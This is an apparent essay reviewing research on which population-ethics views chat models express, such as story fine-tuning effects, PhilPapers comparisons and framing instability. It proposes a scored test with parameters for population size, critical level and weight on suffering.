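Both models strongly favoured the present-focused charities, but the descriptions gave them a reason to do so that had nothing to do with how much future people matter. In the first pair, the Malaria Bednet Initiative saves about one child's life for every several thousand dollars, according to independent evaluations. The Pathogen Surveillance Foundation looks for new diseases, and its effectiveness "depends on whether dangerous pathogens actually emerge in the coming decades". A donor who cared equally about every generation could still choose the bednets because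 the evidence for them is better. Cocola and colleagues wrote the descriptions this way on purpose, because preferring measurable results is part of the present-focused position. The models' choices therefore don't show whether they doubted the value of future people or the effectiveness of the future-focused charities.

The pairs also don't separate future people from present ones very well. A pandemic or an asteroid strike in the next few decades would kill many people alive today, so someone who cared only about present people might support pathogen surveillance. And children saved by bednets may grow up and have children of their own, an effect that Broome says economists leave out when they value road safety.

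### What a few thousand stories changed

Cocola and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them a little further on a small set of examples. They used GPT-5.4-mini to write 6,000 short stories in which one character defends the future-focused or the present-focused position while another asks questions and sometimes pushes back. They discarded stories in which the advocate hedged or conceded. Small details, such as an old Yale sweatshirt or a cup with a Wichita State logo, showed where the advocate had studied.

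The researchers made three versions of this collection by changing only the names of the universities. In the first, every future-focused advocate was linked to an elite university and every present-focused advocate to a less prestigious one. The second reversed this, and the third, a control, assigned universities at random. Half the stories in each version argued for the future and half for the present. The researchers trained each model four times on each version and averaged the results.

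| Extra training | GPT-4.1, future-focused answers | GPT-4.1, future-focused charity | Kimi-K2.6, future-focused answers | Kimi-K2.6, future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Stories with random universities | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite characters future-focused | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Elite characters present-focused | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

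Changing the sweatshirts and cups had a large effect. With identical arguments, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers 54.8% of the time when the future's advocates came from places like Yale, and 21.1% of the time when they came from places like Wichita State. Cocola and colleagues suspect that the character a chat model plays with users resembles people from elite universities more than it resembles other people, and so absorbs more from them. The model may instead simply defer to prestige, though they cite earlier work that counts somewhat against this explanation.

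Even the control stories, which gave both sides equal time and prestige, raised the probability that GPT-4.1 would choose the future-focused pathogen charity over bednets from 16.3% to 69.2%. Since a balanced debate changed its answers this much, GPT-4.1 can't have had a settled preference for bednets.

The same control stories moved GPT-4.1's open answers only from 25.2% to 27.5%. But after fine-tuning, the model almost always took a side, so present-focused answers must, on balance, have replaced most of the mixed ones. The stories made GPT-4.1 argue for the present more often in open answers, while making it much more likely to give money to the future. So it didn't learn a single view from the stories and apply it to both kinds of question.

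Open answers are not generally more stable than charity choices. Kimi-K2.6's open-answer score rose from 23.3% to 61.3% after the control stories, almost as sharply as its charity score. Even when all the characters from Yale and Cambridge argued for the present, both of its scores were about the same as after the control stories, or slightly higher. GPT-4.1's charity score was also still well above its original level then, at 44.8%.

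It is unclear why balanced stories pushed the models towards the future. Cocola and colleagues report that fine-tuning on neutral stories also shifted models' choices in some of their other experiments. One possible explanation, still untested, is that the models had rarely produced the case for the future in such detail before, so 3,000 stories in its favour affected them more than 3,000 stories repeating a position they already leaned towards.

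Training on thousands of stories about a subject is also a stronger intervention than a conversation, so these results don't show that a user could talk GPT-4.1 out of its answer or that rewording the question would change it. But they show that developers could easily shift such answers, perhaps without meaning to, which matters for whether they should train models to hold a view at all.

### Where to give and where to work

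Models don't always favour the present when the question is about money or careers. *The AIs seem like EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a quick test of this in May 2026. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the ways of helping others that do the most good. The test covered ten configurations of seven models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Each answered one question about where it would give money and another about which jobs are morally best. The second question told the model to pick an answer despite disagreement, because the models typically hedged without this instruction.

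When asked about donations, eight of the ten models ranked effective global health charities first. Six mentioned catastrophic risks from AI, but none ranked them first. When asked about careers, seven ranked work on those risks first or second, and only Sonnet 4.6 ranked global health first. Mostly the same models thus looked present-focused on donations but future-focused on careers.

This needn't be inconsistent. Someone might think that money achieves most by buying proven treatments, while preventing a catastrophe depends more on talented people. The post describes this combination as fairly middle of the road within effective altruism. But the result suggests that combining questions about careers and donations into one score, as Cocola and colleagues did, can hide a real difference between the two.

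The test is small, since the author scored only one answer to each question from each configuration, and the author had to make some arbitrary decisions about what counted as a separate cause. The author later added that the results depended more on wording than they first appeared to. One commenter doubted that the answers showed any special influence from effective altruists. The commenter argued that few people ask in the abstract where to give money, and those who do so online are often close to the movement, so a model that gave the most common answer would sound like an effective altruist anyway.

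If the commenter is right, these answers still describe the models' stance, since a stance is only a pattern of answers. But the pattern might disappear when a question sounds less like one effective altruists ask. The commenter asked Gemini a more personal version, in which a parent who has just taken a child to hospital wants to help less fortunate families, and saw nothing resembling effective altruism.

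Neither question shows what view a model would express about creating people, because members of the movement disagree about population ethics. Someone who places no value on future births can still fund malaria treatment because it saves existing children, and work on AI risk because a catastrophe could kill everyone now alive.

### Concern for everyone equally

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measures impartiality more directly. It uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a short questionnaire on which people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with moral statements. Some statements concern impartial beneficence, the idea that we should care about everyone's wellbeing equally and accept real sacrifices to help strangers. Others concern instrumental harm, which is harming some people for a greater good.

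Most of the 15 models tested favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. Ordinary people have weaker views on both. In a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries, the average ratings were 3.88 for impartial beneficence and 3.38 for instrumental harm, both just below the midpoint of 4.

The models' answers also varied with their size, and the researchers threw out 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers were too inconsistent to be informative. They tested only chat models and similar systems, and only in English. The paper came out in March 2025, and newer models may answer differently.

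An impartial model need not welcome happy births. The total view is impartial and does welcome them, but impartiality is about how to treat people who exist or will exist, not about how many there should be. A person-affecting theorist can hold that a stranger's pain matters exactly as much as a brother's and still be neutral about whether another stranger comes into existence.

### A survey of philosophy without a question on creating lives

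In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 philosophers answered up to 100 questions, but none of the questions is about creating lives. The survey therefore offers no direct comparison between models and philosophers on this topic. The nearest questions concern abortion, human genetic engineering, immortality and what makes a life go well. Another asks respondents to choose between consequentialism (roughly, judging acts by their outcomes), deontology (duties and constraints) and virtue ethics (good character). But a consequentialist can hold the total view, the average view or a critical-level view, so choosing consequentialism doesn't show which population ethics a philosopher accepts.

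The philosopher David Freeborn gave this survey to various AI models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that the models often agree with one another where philosophers disagree, and that their answers tend to match the clusters of beliefs common among effective altruists and "Bayesian rationalists", who try to reason explicitly in probabilities. The models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, whereas 48% of the philosophers thought eating meat was permissible in ordinary circumstances. Freeborn cautions against calling these answers beliefs, because models often play a role the prompt suggests and may change their answers under pressure in conversation.

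Freeborn found that the models favoured reasons over value when asked which normative concept is most fundamental, while more of the philosophers chose value. This may bear on population ethics, because Frick's defence of the asymmetry also starts from reasons, whereas the total view is a theory of value. But it gives little reason to expect these models to lean towards Frick, since Parfit also came to treat reasons as fundamental, yet spent decades looking for a theory of which populations are better.

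In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, with details such as their specialisms and where they earned their doctorates, and asked the models to answer the survey as each philosopher would. The models' answers varied less than the philosophers' own. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance within a question was 0.026 to 0.043 for the models and 0.062 for the philosophers. The models also tended to give specialists in the same field the same views.

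One of the seven was a version of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B that Shi and Haupt had fine-tuned on results from an earlier PhilPapers survey. Fine-tuning made the relationships between its answers to different questions more like those in philosophers' answers. But it also reduced the variance from 0.042 to 0.028, so the imitations disagreed with one another even less.

The comparison is imperfect because the real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, usually those in their own areas, while the models answered between 36% and 70%. It also measures how models portray other people, not which views they express as their own. Still, it is a good reason not to use simulated philosophers to estimate how many real ones accept the repugnant conclusion, because models may well overstate how much population ethicists agree.

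An earlier and much simpler test shows that a model's choice of moral theory can be a poor guide to its judgements. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports single responses from five models to the survey's 40 main questions. The prompt asked how they would answer "if you had opinions on them". All five would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, including DeepSeek-R1, which had endorsed deontology. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both chose virtue ethics, but only GPT-4o would push a man off a footbridge to save five others, which 22% of the philosophers thought one ought to do. It might be just as hard to predict how a model that says it accepts the total view would answer a question about a billion people at level 1.

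## How to test which view a chat model expresses

An obvious way to test whether a model accepts the total view is to ask it about a vast population of barely happy people. In 2026 a user of Opper's website described two worlds to six models. World A had 10 billion people with an extremely high quality of life, and World Z had 100 trillion people whose lives were barely worth living. The user asked whether we should create World Z instead of World A "to maximize the total sum of happiness in the universe". Five of the models answered yes.

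The poll mostly measured whether models follow instructions, and several of them pointed out that it shows very little about population ethics. Claude Opus 4.8 voted yes because the question "explicitly fixes the decision rule", but called World Z morally unattractive. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6 gave the same reason, and Kimi added that "No" would be correct if the question had asked for the most intuitively appealing world. Of these five models, only Gemini 3.5 Flash defended the goal itself, arguing that caring about averages would mean preferring one extremely happy person to billions of very happy ones. Perplexity's Sonar Pro voted no because it rejected the goal.

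The question wasn't a good test of arithmetic either, because it gave no happiness levels and the models had to guess. World Z has 10,000 times as many people as World A, so its total is larger only if each of its lives is worth more than a ten-thousandth of a life in World A. Gemini wrote that any positive value, however small, would be enough. But if people in World A live at level 100 and people in World Z at level 0.005, World A has twice as much total happiness.

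A better question would give numbers, set no goal, and ask which outcome is better instead of what we should create. Each model would also answer in a fresh conversation, whereas the models in this poll saw one another's replies. Since one answer isn't enough to identify a model's view, the test below uses a set of questions and a formula to find the view that best fits the answers. The test is a new proposal, and nobody has run it yet.

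### A formula for the answers

Suppose everyone in a population of *n* people has the same welfare level *w*. We can score the population as

*V* = *n*^*a* × (*v*(*w*) − *c*)

where *v*(*w*) is simply *w* when the level is above zero, and *k* × *w* when it is below. (The letters *a* and *w* had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Three numbers describe a view:

- *a* is the weight on numbers. If it is 1, doubling a happy population doubles its value when *c* is zero. If it is 0, size makes no difference.
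- *c* is the critical level.
- *k* is the weight on suffering.

Setting *a* to 1 gives the total view if *c* is 0 and a critical-level view if *c* is positive. Setting *a* to 0 gives the average view, and values of *a* between 0 and 1 behave roughly like a variable-value view.

A model may choose one population 70 times out of 100 and the other 30 times, so we also need a rule that links scores to frequencies. The raw difference in scores won't do, because it is 4.9 million on the total view and 50 on the average view for the same pair of civilizations. We can divide it by the combined size of the two scores, ignoring minus signs:

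*D* = (*V*₁ − *V*₂) / (|*V*₁| + |*V*₂|)

*D* runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a tie. A logistic rule then gives the probability of choosing the first population:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × *D*))

If the scores are tied, the probability is 50%, and *s* sets how quickly it moves towards 0% or 100% as the gap between the scores grows. To fit the formula, we try many combinations of *a*, *c*, *k* and *s* and keep the one that makes the observed answers most probable.

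The logistic rule is a natural choice for language models, which give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) an internal score and convert the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this conversion is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice. When the only options are "A" and "B", the probability of each is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. The paper uses this equivalence to estimate how averse twelve language models were to financial risk. It reads the scores directly from models whose workings are public and estimates them from repeated answers for the others.

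They also found that adding a third investment, worse than both of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, although its order of preference was fairly stable. In a test of population ethics, the point at which a model switches from one population to the other is therefore better evidence than whether it chose a population 70% or 80% of the time.

### Telling two views apart

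Suppose a model prefers 1,000 people at level 100 to 100,000 people at level 50. One explanation is that it gives little weight to population size. If *c* is 0, the smaller population scores higher when 1,000^*a* × 100 is more than 100,000^*a* × 50. This simplifies to 100^*a* < 2, which holds when *a* is below about 0.15.

Another explanation is a high critical level, which has to be above about 49.5 if *a* is 1. Mixtures of the two are also possible explanations, such as a critical level of 20 with *a* at 0.2.

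A second question, whether 1,000 or 10,000 people at level 30 would be better, separates the two explanations. If *a* is 0.1 and *c* is 0, the larger group scores about 75 and the smaller about 60, so a model with this view prefers the larger group. If *a* is 1 and *c* is 60, the larger group scores −300,000 and the smaller −30,000, so a model with this view prefers the smaller group.

We can use the same trick to locate the critical level more precisely. When two groups live at the same level and differ only in size, the formula ranks the larger one higher if that level is above *c* and the smaller one higher if it is below, for any positive *a*. So we can ask the question at levels 5, 10, 20 and so on, and see where the model switches from the smaller group to the larger. Once we know *c*, we can find *a* by asking questions that trade the number of people against their happiness.

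The table shows which population scores higher in five comparisons.

| Comparison | Total view | Average view | *a* = 0.1, *c* = 0 | *a* = 1, *c* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 100 or 100,000 at 50 | Larger | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| 1,000 or 10,000, all at 30 | Larger | Tie | Larger | Smaller |
| 1,000 or 10,000, all at 80 | Larger | Tie | Larger | Larger |
| 4,000 at −60 or 6,000 at −40 | Tie | Larger | Larger | Smaller |
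| 1,000 at 100 or 1 billion at 50 | Larger | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |

The formula's weakness in the last comparison is that *n*^*a* has no ceiling, unlike a true variable-value view, so it favors the billion unless *a* is below about 0.05. If a model answers as people did in Caviola and colleagues' Study 3c, where a ceiling fitted well, we should replace *n*^*a* with a function that levels off.

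The formula also can't represent a dislike of enormous populations, which participants in Study 3a seemed to have. We should ask about the same level of happiness at several population sizes, so that we don't mistake this dislike for a critical level.

### Finding the weight on suffering

To learn much about *k*, we need populations that contain both happiness and suffering. In the comparisons so far, a happy population scores higher than a miserable one whatever *k* is, and when both are miserable and *c* is 0, *k* multiplies both scores and cancels out. For mixed populations, we can replace *v*(*w*) in the formula with the average of *v* across everyone.

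For example, everyone in one world of 1,000 people lives at level 20. In a second world of the same size, 800 people live at 50 and 200 at −50. Because the sizes are equal, *a* and *c* drop out. The average is 20 in the first world and 40 − 10*k* in the second, so the second is better if *k* is below 2. If everyone in the first world lives at 25 instead, the second is better only if *k* is below 1.5. A model that chooses the second world when the first is at 20, but not when it is at 25, has a *k* between 1.5 and 2.

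A model might also avoid the mixed world because that world is unequal. To check, we can raise everybody by 50 points, which makes the choice one between 1,000 people at 70 and a world with 800 people at 100 and 200 at 0. The gaps are the same but nobody suffers, and the formula ranks the unequal world higher for every value of *k*. If the model still chooses the equal world, *k* doesn't explain its choice.

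Asking what share of people must be happy, as Caviola and colleagues did, is less suitable here because the answer depends on both *k* and *c*. Suppose a model gives happiness and suffering equal weight but has a critical level of 20. For a world of people at 50 and −50, its answer would be 70%, and we could wrongly conclude that it gives suffering 2.3 times as much weight as happiness. Asking the question in both its usual and reversed forms is still useful for comparing models with people.

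### Why neutrality needs its own questions

The formula gives every population a score, so any two must be ranked or tied. It therefore cannot represent the most defensible form of neutrality, on which a world with Ann and a world without her are incomparable. We can test for this view with three questions that each allow the answer "neither better nor worse". Bob and Carol's lives are the same throughout.

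1. Is the village better or worse with Ann at level 50 than without her?
2. Is it better or worse with Ann at level 51 than without her?
3. Is it better or worse with Ann at level 51 than with Ann at level 50?

If a model treats the world with Ann at 50 as exactly as good as the world without her, one extra point should make the world with Ann better, so the answers should be "neither", "better" and "better". If it treats the two worlds as incomparable, one extra point won't make the world with Ann better than the world without her, so the answers should be "neither", "neither" and "better". The advantage of this method is that the model doesn't have to choose between technical terms such as "equal" and "incommensurate".

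We can then vary Ann's level on the scale. Answers of "neither" at every positive level and "worse" at every negative level would fit the procreation asymmetry. A switch from "worse" to "better" at level 20 would suggest a critical level there.

A cautious model might choose "neither" for anything that sounds controversial. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing a side. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice would have hidden this, but we also learn little from a model that always gives a neutral answer. The test therefore needs a control question with an easy answer, such as whether the village is better if Bob lives at 60 instead of 50. A model that chooses "neither" here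 is avoiding the question or ignoring the numbers.

Forced choices can still reveal indifference if we ask each question in both orders. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which was listed first. It always chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000, and always chose the car when the amount was lowered to $1,000. The paper concluded that "always pick A" was GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference. Treating such answers as a 50–50 split helped predict other choices by a wide range of models, which supports this conclusion.

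But if the model had valued the car at exactly $3,000, $3,001 should have been enough to make it choose the money. The experiment went straight to $10,000, so it couldn't show whether the model considered the car and the money equal in value or incomparable. A forced choice about Ann would have the same problem unless it included the small improvement.

### Asking more than once

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues introduced the basic statistical methods for surveying models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. The right choice was obvious in about half of them, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and unclear in the rest, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die.

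The researchers put each scenario to the models in three formats. The model had to answer "A" or "B" in the first, repeat its chosen action word for word in the second, and say yes or no to whether it preferred one action to the other in the third. They used each format with the actions in both orders, which made six versions. They collected five or ten answers to each version, starting a new conversation every time, and averaged across the versions to get the probability of each action.

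A model can average 50% for different reasons. One model might choose each action half the time in every version, which suggests that it has no clear preference. Another might always choose the first action in three versions and always the second in the other three, which suggests that it is responding to the format. Scherrer and colleagues separated these cases by measuring how uncertain the answers are within each version and how similar they are across versions. The first model would score high on both measures and the second would score low on both. In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) give the example of a model that always picks the first option, whose answers would look highly certain within any one version.

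Most of the models were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios. A few large commercial ones had clear preferences and tended to agree with one another. These models are now very old, but the measures would work just as well on questions about Ann or the two civilizations.

The number of answers needed depends on how precise the percentage must be. If a model chooses each of two options half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 answers, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. Sampling also requires a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects each word, and at zero a model will usually give the same answer every time. A hundred answers from one model resemble one person answering a hundred times and forgetting each answer, rather than a hundred people answering once, so extra samples can't make up for having too few questions.

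### From separate answers to a ranking

Scherrer and colleagues looked at scenarios one at a time, while Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices were consistent with one another. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. For each model, they then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, choosing the numbers that best reproduced the model's choices. The utilities reproduced choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

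They also varied quantities, much as the test proposed here does. For example, they compared different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a logarithmic curve to each country's utilities, so each extra life adds less than the one before. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But a model that gives less weight to each extra life in these comparisons might still rank populations only by total welfare when asked which one should come into existence.

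Later work confirms that a single ranking can predict choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to the choices of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. However, the paper is mainly about a gap between these fitted utilities and how the models behave. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one ranking may also not be enough. A model might answer some questions in line with the total view and others in line with the average view. Fitting a single *a* would place the model halfway between the two, at a view that fits neither kind of answer.

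Preferences can also be contradictory even when the fit is good. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, a more desirable version should win at least as often as a less desirable one. Only about 60% of the resulting sequences passed this test. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80% when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time without reasoning and 59% with it.

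This standard is strict, because a sequence fails if its win rate dips from 50% to 48% at a single step. Most sequences did rise overall. Still, the models ranked the seven versions almost perfectly when comparing them directly with each other, so an inability to tell which were better doesn't explain the failures. The test of population ethics should include a similar check, holding one civilization fixed while raising the other from level 10 to 20, 30 and so on. If the model chooses the improving civilization much less often at any step, no values of *a*, *c* and *k* will describe its answers properly.

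### Letters, sentences and refusals

If we have access to a model's internal scores, a single run gives the probabilities of "A" and "B" without sampling. We should also check how much probability goes to everything else. If "A" gets 3%, "B" gets 1% and the other 96% goes to words that begin a refusal, reporting that the model prefers A by three to one would be misleading.

Single-letter answers are easy to count, but users rarely ask for them. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities fitted to such answers also predict how models answer open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. In *Story Imprinting*, extra training changed GPT-4.1's choices between charities far more than its written opinions. The test should therefore present the same cases as both single-letter choices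 and open questions, and report the results separately. It should also run models with and without reasoning, since most of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways were more coherent with reasoning.

Written answers need careful coding. Many open by saying that the question is contested and then take a side anyway. The instructions for the judge in *Story Imprinting* warn about exactly this, so that it doesn't mistake a polite opening for a refusal to choose. For questions about Ann, a coder needs at least these categories:

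- better with her
- worse with her
- exactly as good
- impossible to rank
- dependent on a fact that the question leaves open
- a survey of views without a choice
- a refusal

The answer "It depends on your ethical theory" should be coded as a survey of views, because it doesn't identify a missing fact. Two people should code a sample of the answers independently before a model codes the rest.

How we count refusals can change the result. When a model gave no valid answer to one version of a scenario, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a probability of 50%, which makes a model that refuses look the same as one that picks each option half the time. Leaving refusals out can be just as misleading. If 60 of 100 answers describe the debate without taking a position, 30 say "better" and 10 say "exactly as good", then "better" makes up 75% of the answers that take a position but only 30% of all answers.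 Both figures belong in the results. Scherrer and colleagues also found that models would answer if told not to say that they were language models and couldn't answer moral questions. This instruction is useful, but answers given under it need a separate column because they show how a model responds when told not to refuse.

### Does the model understand zero?

Caviola and colleagues excluded participants who misunderstood the happiness scale, and models need similar checks. A model can repeat that 0 is neutral by copying the definition from the prompt, so the check should require it to use the scale. For example, the tester could ask whether someone at level 5 has a life worth living, or whether 4,000 people at 60 have more total happiness than 6,000 at 40. These questions should come in a separate conversation, since calculating totals might make the model give total happiness more weight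 in its moral answers.

A model can pass these checks and still treat 30 out of 100 as a bad score. We can test for this by relabeling the scale to run from 0 to 200, with a neutral life at 100. The people at level 30 are now at 130, but their lives are the same. If the model preferred 1,000 such people to 10,000 on the old scale and now prefers the 10,000, the low number probably caused its first answer, and we shouldn't infer a critical level from that answer.

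### Familiar cases and human wording

Five of the six models in the World Z poll mentioned the repugnant conclusion by name, although the question didn't include the term. Some may have picked it up from one another, but their training data probably included many discussions of the case. When a model recognizes the case, its answer may reflect what philosophers usually write about it rather than how the model handles similar choices.

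In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies of models' moral judgements and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Only 28 checked whether judgements were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

Most of the test should therefore use unfamiliar numbers and settings, with no World A or World Z. After fitting *a*, *c* and *k* to the unfamiliar cases, we can predict the model's answer to Parfit's original case and check whether recognising the case changes that answer. If the fitted view implies the repugnant conclusion but the model rejects it in Parfit's case, that answer is a poor guide to the model's other judgements.

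To compare a model with people, we need to use the wording that people saw. Caviola and colleagues' questions are suitable because they define the scale and include a neutral newcomer as a control. Their published materials may be in models' training data, so we should ask each question once in its original wording and once with new names and numbers. If the model answers both versions similarly, we can compare it with the human participants more confidently. We should compare its answers with the full range of human answers and not only with the averages, which can hide distinct groups.

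## Whether the answers stay the same when the question is reworded

A model whose answers fit the total view well may still answer differently when a user describes the same populations in other words. The fit can hide this because it averages over all the wordings. Three kinds of failure should be measured separately: a model may change its answer when only the wording changes, its preferences among several populations may be circular, or it may state a principle and then give verdicts that conflict with it.

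### Measuring the three failures

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, measure the effect of rewording by finding how often a model favours an option under each wording, then subtracting the lowest rate from the highest. If a model calls the happy child's birth an improvement in 70% of its answers to one wording and 40% of its answers to another, the score is 0.3. A score of 0 means that wording makes no difference, and 1 means a complete reversal. Chance alone produces some gap, which grows with the number of wordings tried, so we should also subtract the gap we would expect if wording had no effect.

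Parfit's argument is a good place to look for cycles in a model's preferences. A model might say that adding happy people improves a world, and that making everyone equally well off then improves it again, yet still prefer the original world to the final one. The rate of such cycles is the share of triples of populations in which the model's majority choices form a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three choices are cyclic, so a score of 20% is only slightly better than chance.

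The largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study rarely showed cyclic preferences, but few of the outcomes in the study would lead anyone to form them. A model may also accept every round of Parfit's argument when we repeat it 21 times, and reject only the conclusion. To detect this, we have to ask about each step and then ask the model to compare the first population with the last.

For the third failure, we can ask the model in a separate conversation which of several plainly worded principles it accepts. We then work out what that principle implies for each case and count the verdicts that conflict with it. Accepting neutrality, for instance, conflicts with the verdict that adding a happy person who affects nobody else improves the world. We should count only cases on which the principles disagree, since nearly all views agree on the easy cases. The principle the model accepts should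 also predict its verdicts better than the principles it rejects.

### Evidence from other moral questions

Nobody seems to have published any of these measures for questions about creating lives. The results below come from questions about runaway trolleys, robberies and driverless cars, so applying them to population ethics is an inference. None of the studies includes the strongest current models.

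Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an earlier experiment on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". Each figure comes from 100 requests in March 2026 to a 2024 version of the model.

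Himmelreich attributes the gap to refusals triggered by the request for advice. When asked "Should I", GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. But it also said no 17% of the time, slightly more often than yes, so the refusals can't simply have masked a preference for pulling the lever. The advice wording can't be the whole cause either, because GPT-4o said yes every time to a third version of the prompt, which apparently still asked "Should I" but described the scenario in full instead of just naming the trolley problem.

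Himmelreich calls the versions equivalent, but an act can be permissible without being something one should do. GPT-4o-mini's answers about pushing a man off a footbridge fit that distinction. It called pushing him permissible 92% of the time but said that the user should push him only 7% of the time. (This may be luck, because the same model also kept answering yes to the trolley question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".)

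Nine days before the 14% result, the same version of GPT-4o answered yes to the identical question 30% of the time. OpenAI may have changed the software around the model in between. When comparing two wordings, alternating them on the same day reduces the risk of mistaking a change in the service for an effect of wording.

Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. In some runs, the models had to agree or disagree that the person should do it, and in others that the person should not. If exactly one of the two statements is right, a model's rates of agreement with them should add up to 100%. The rates, averaged over the dilemmas, were as follows.

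| Models | Agree that the person should | Agree that the person should not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight American commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models mostly rejected both statements. The American models look nearly coherent only because errors in different dilemmas cancelled out. In the robbery case, they agreed 40% of the time that the repairman should rob the store, but only 2% of the time that he should not. It seems unlikely that they favoured robbery so strongly. The prompt didn't explain what agreeing meant, so some models may have misunderstood the task.

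The sum would be misleading for questions about having children. Someone who thinks a couple may choose whether to have a happy child will reject both "They should have the child" and "They should not have the child". Their answers are consistent even though they sum to zero. Elkins and Chun mention this exception, but found only one case among 198 hand-coded answers. Such judgements would probably be far more common in answers about procreation, so the question needs a third option, "Either choice is fine".

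In 26 of the 198 hand-coded answers (13%), the model's explanation supported the opposite of its verdict. The rate was 32% for the small open models and about 4% for the rest. Models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so in some of these cases the model may have changed its answer while explaining it.

### Labels, suggestions and company

Changing the labels on the options can change a language model's moral judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used 50,000 scenarios in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of the answers from the largest of four open models, Llama 3.1 70B, and 53% of those from the weakest, Llama 2 7B. Across 16 versions of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer every time in only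 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three models did so in at most 1.3%.

Requiring the same answer to all 16 versions is a harsh test for models whose answers vary by chance. A model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would pass in only about 19% of scenarios. Oh and Demberg didn't report how often answers changed when they repeated the same prompt. But putting a pair of vertical bars between the instructions and the scenario changed 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so chance probably accounts for roughly 11% at most. Swapping the "(A)" and "(B)" labels changed 52% of its answers, far more than chance would explain.

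Oh and Demberg also found that an earlier study had listed the larger group in the same position about three quarters of the time. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" therefore appeared to have moral views about the number of people in each group. A test of population ethics could easily have the same flaw if it always listed the larger population second.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradiction rates of up to 78% in *Incoherent by Design?*. They wrote four scenarios and added remarks in the style of deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, with three variants of each. They put these to three small models, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked each pair of variants for conflicts. The 78% comes from one scenario and one style, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Overall, they found conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs (18%), and more than half of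 the combinations of model, scenario and style had none.

Some of the pairs weren't really rewordings. In the scenario with the highest rate, someone tells their mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the shops. One variant describes the lie as a violation of duty and asks "Is this morally correct?", while another asks the same about telling the truth. One of the conflicts in the logic is also doubtful. A model said in one answer that the choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, which most readers wouldn't call a contradiction. The study is better evidence that small models follow a prompt's suggestions than that they contradict themselves.

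Answers can also shift after models discuss a question. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate harmful acts that benefit more people, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion among two or three copies of the same model. Discussion raised the odds of a more favourable rating by about 80% when the act meant harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to their death, but did not significantly change ratings when the harm was indirect.

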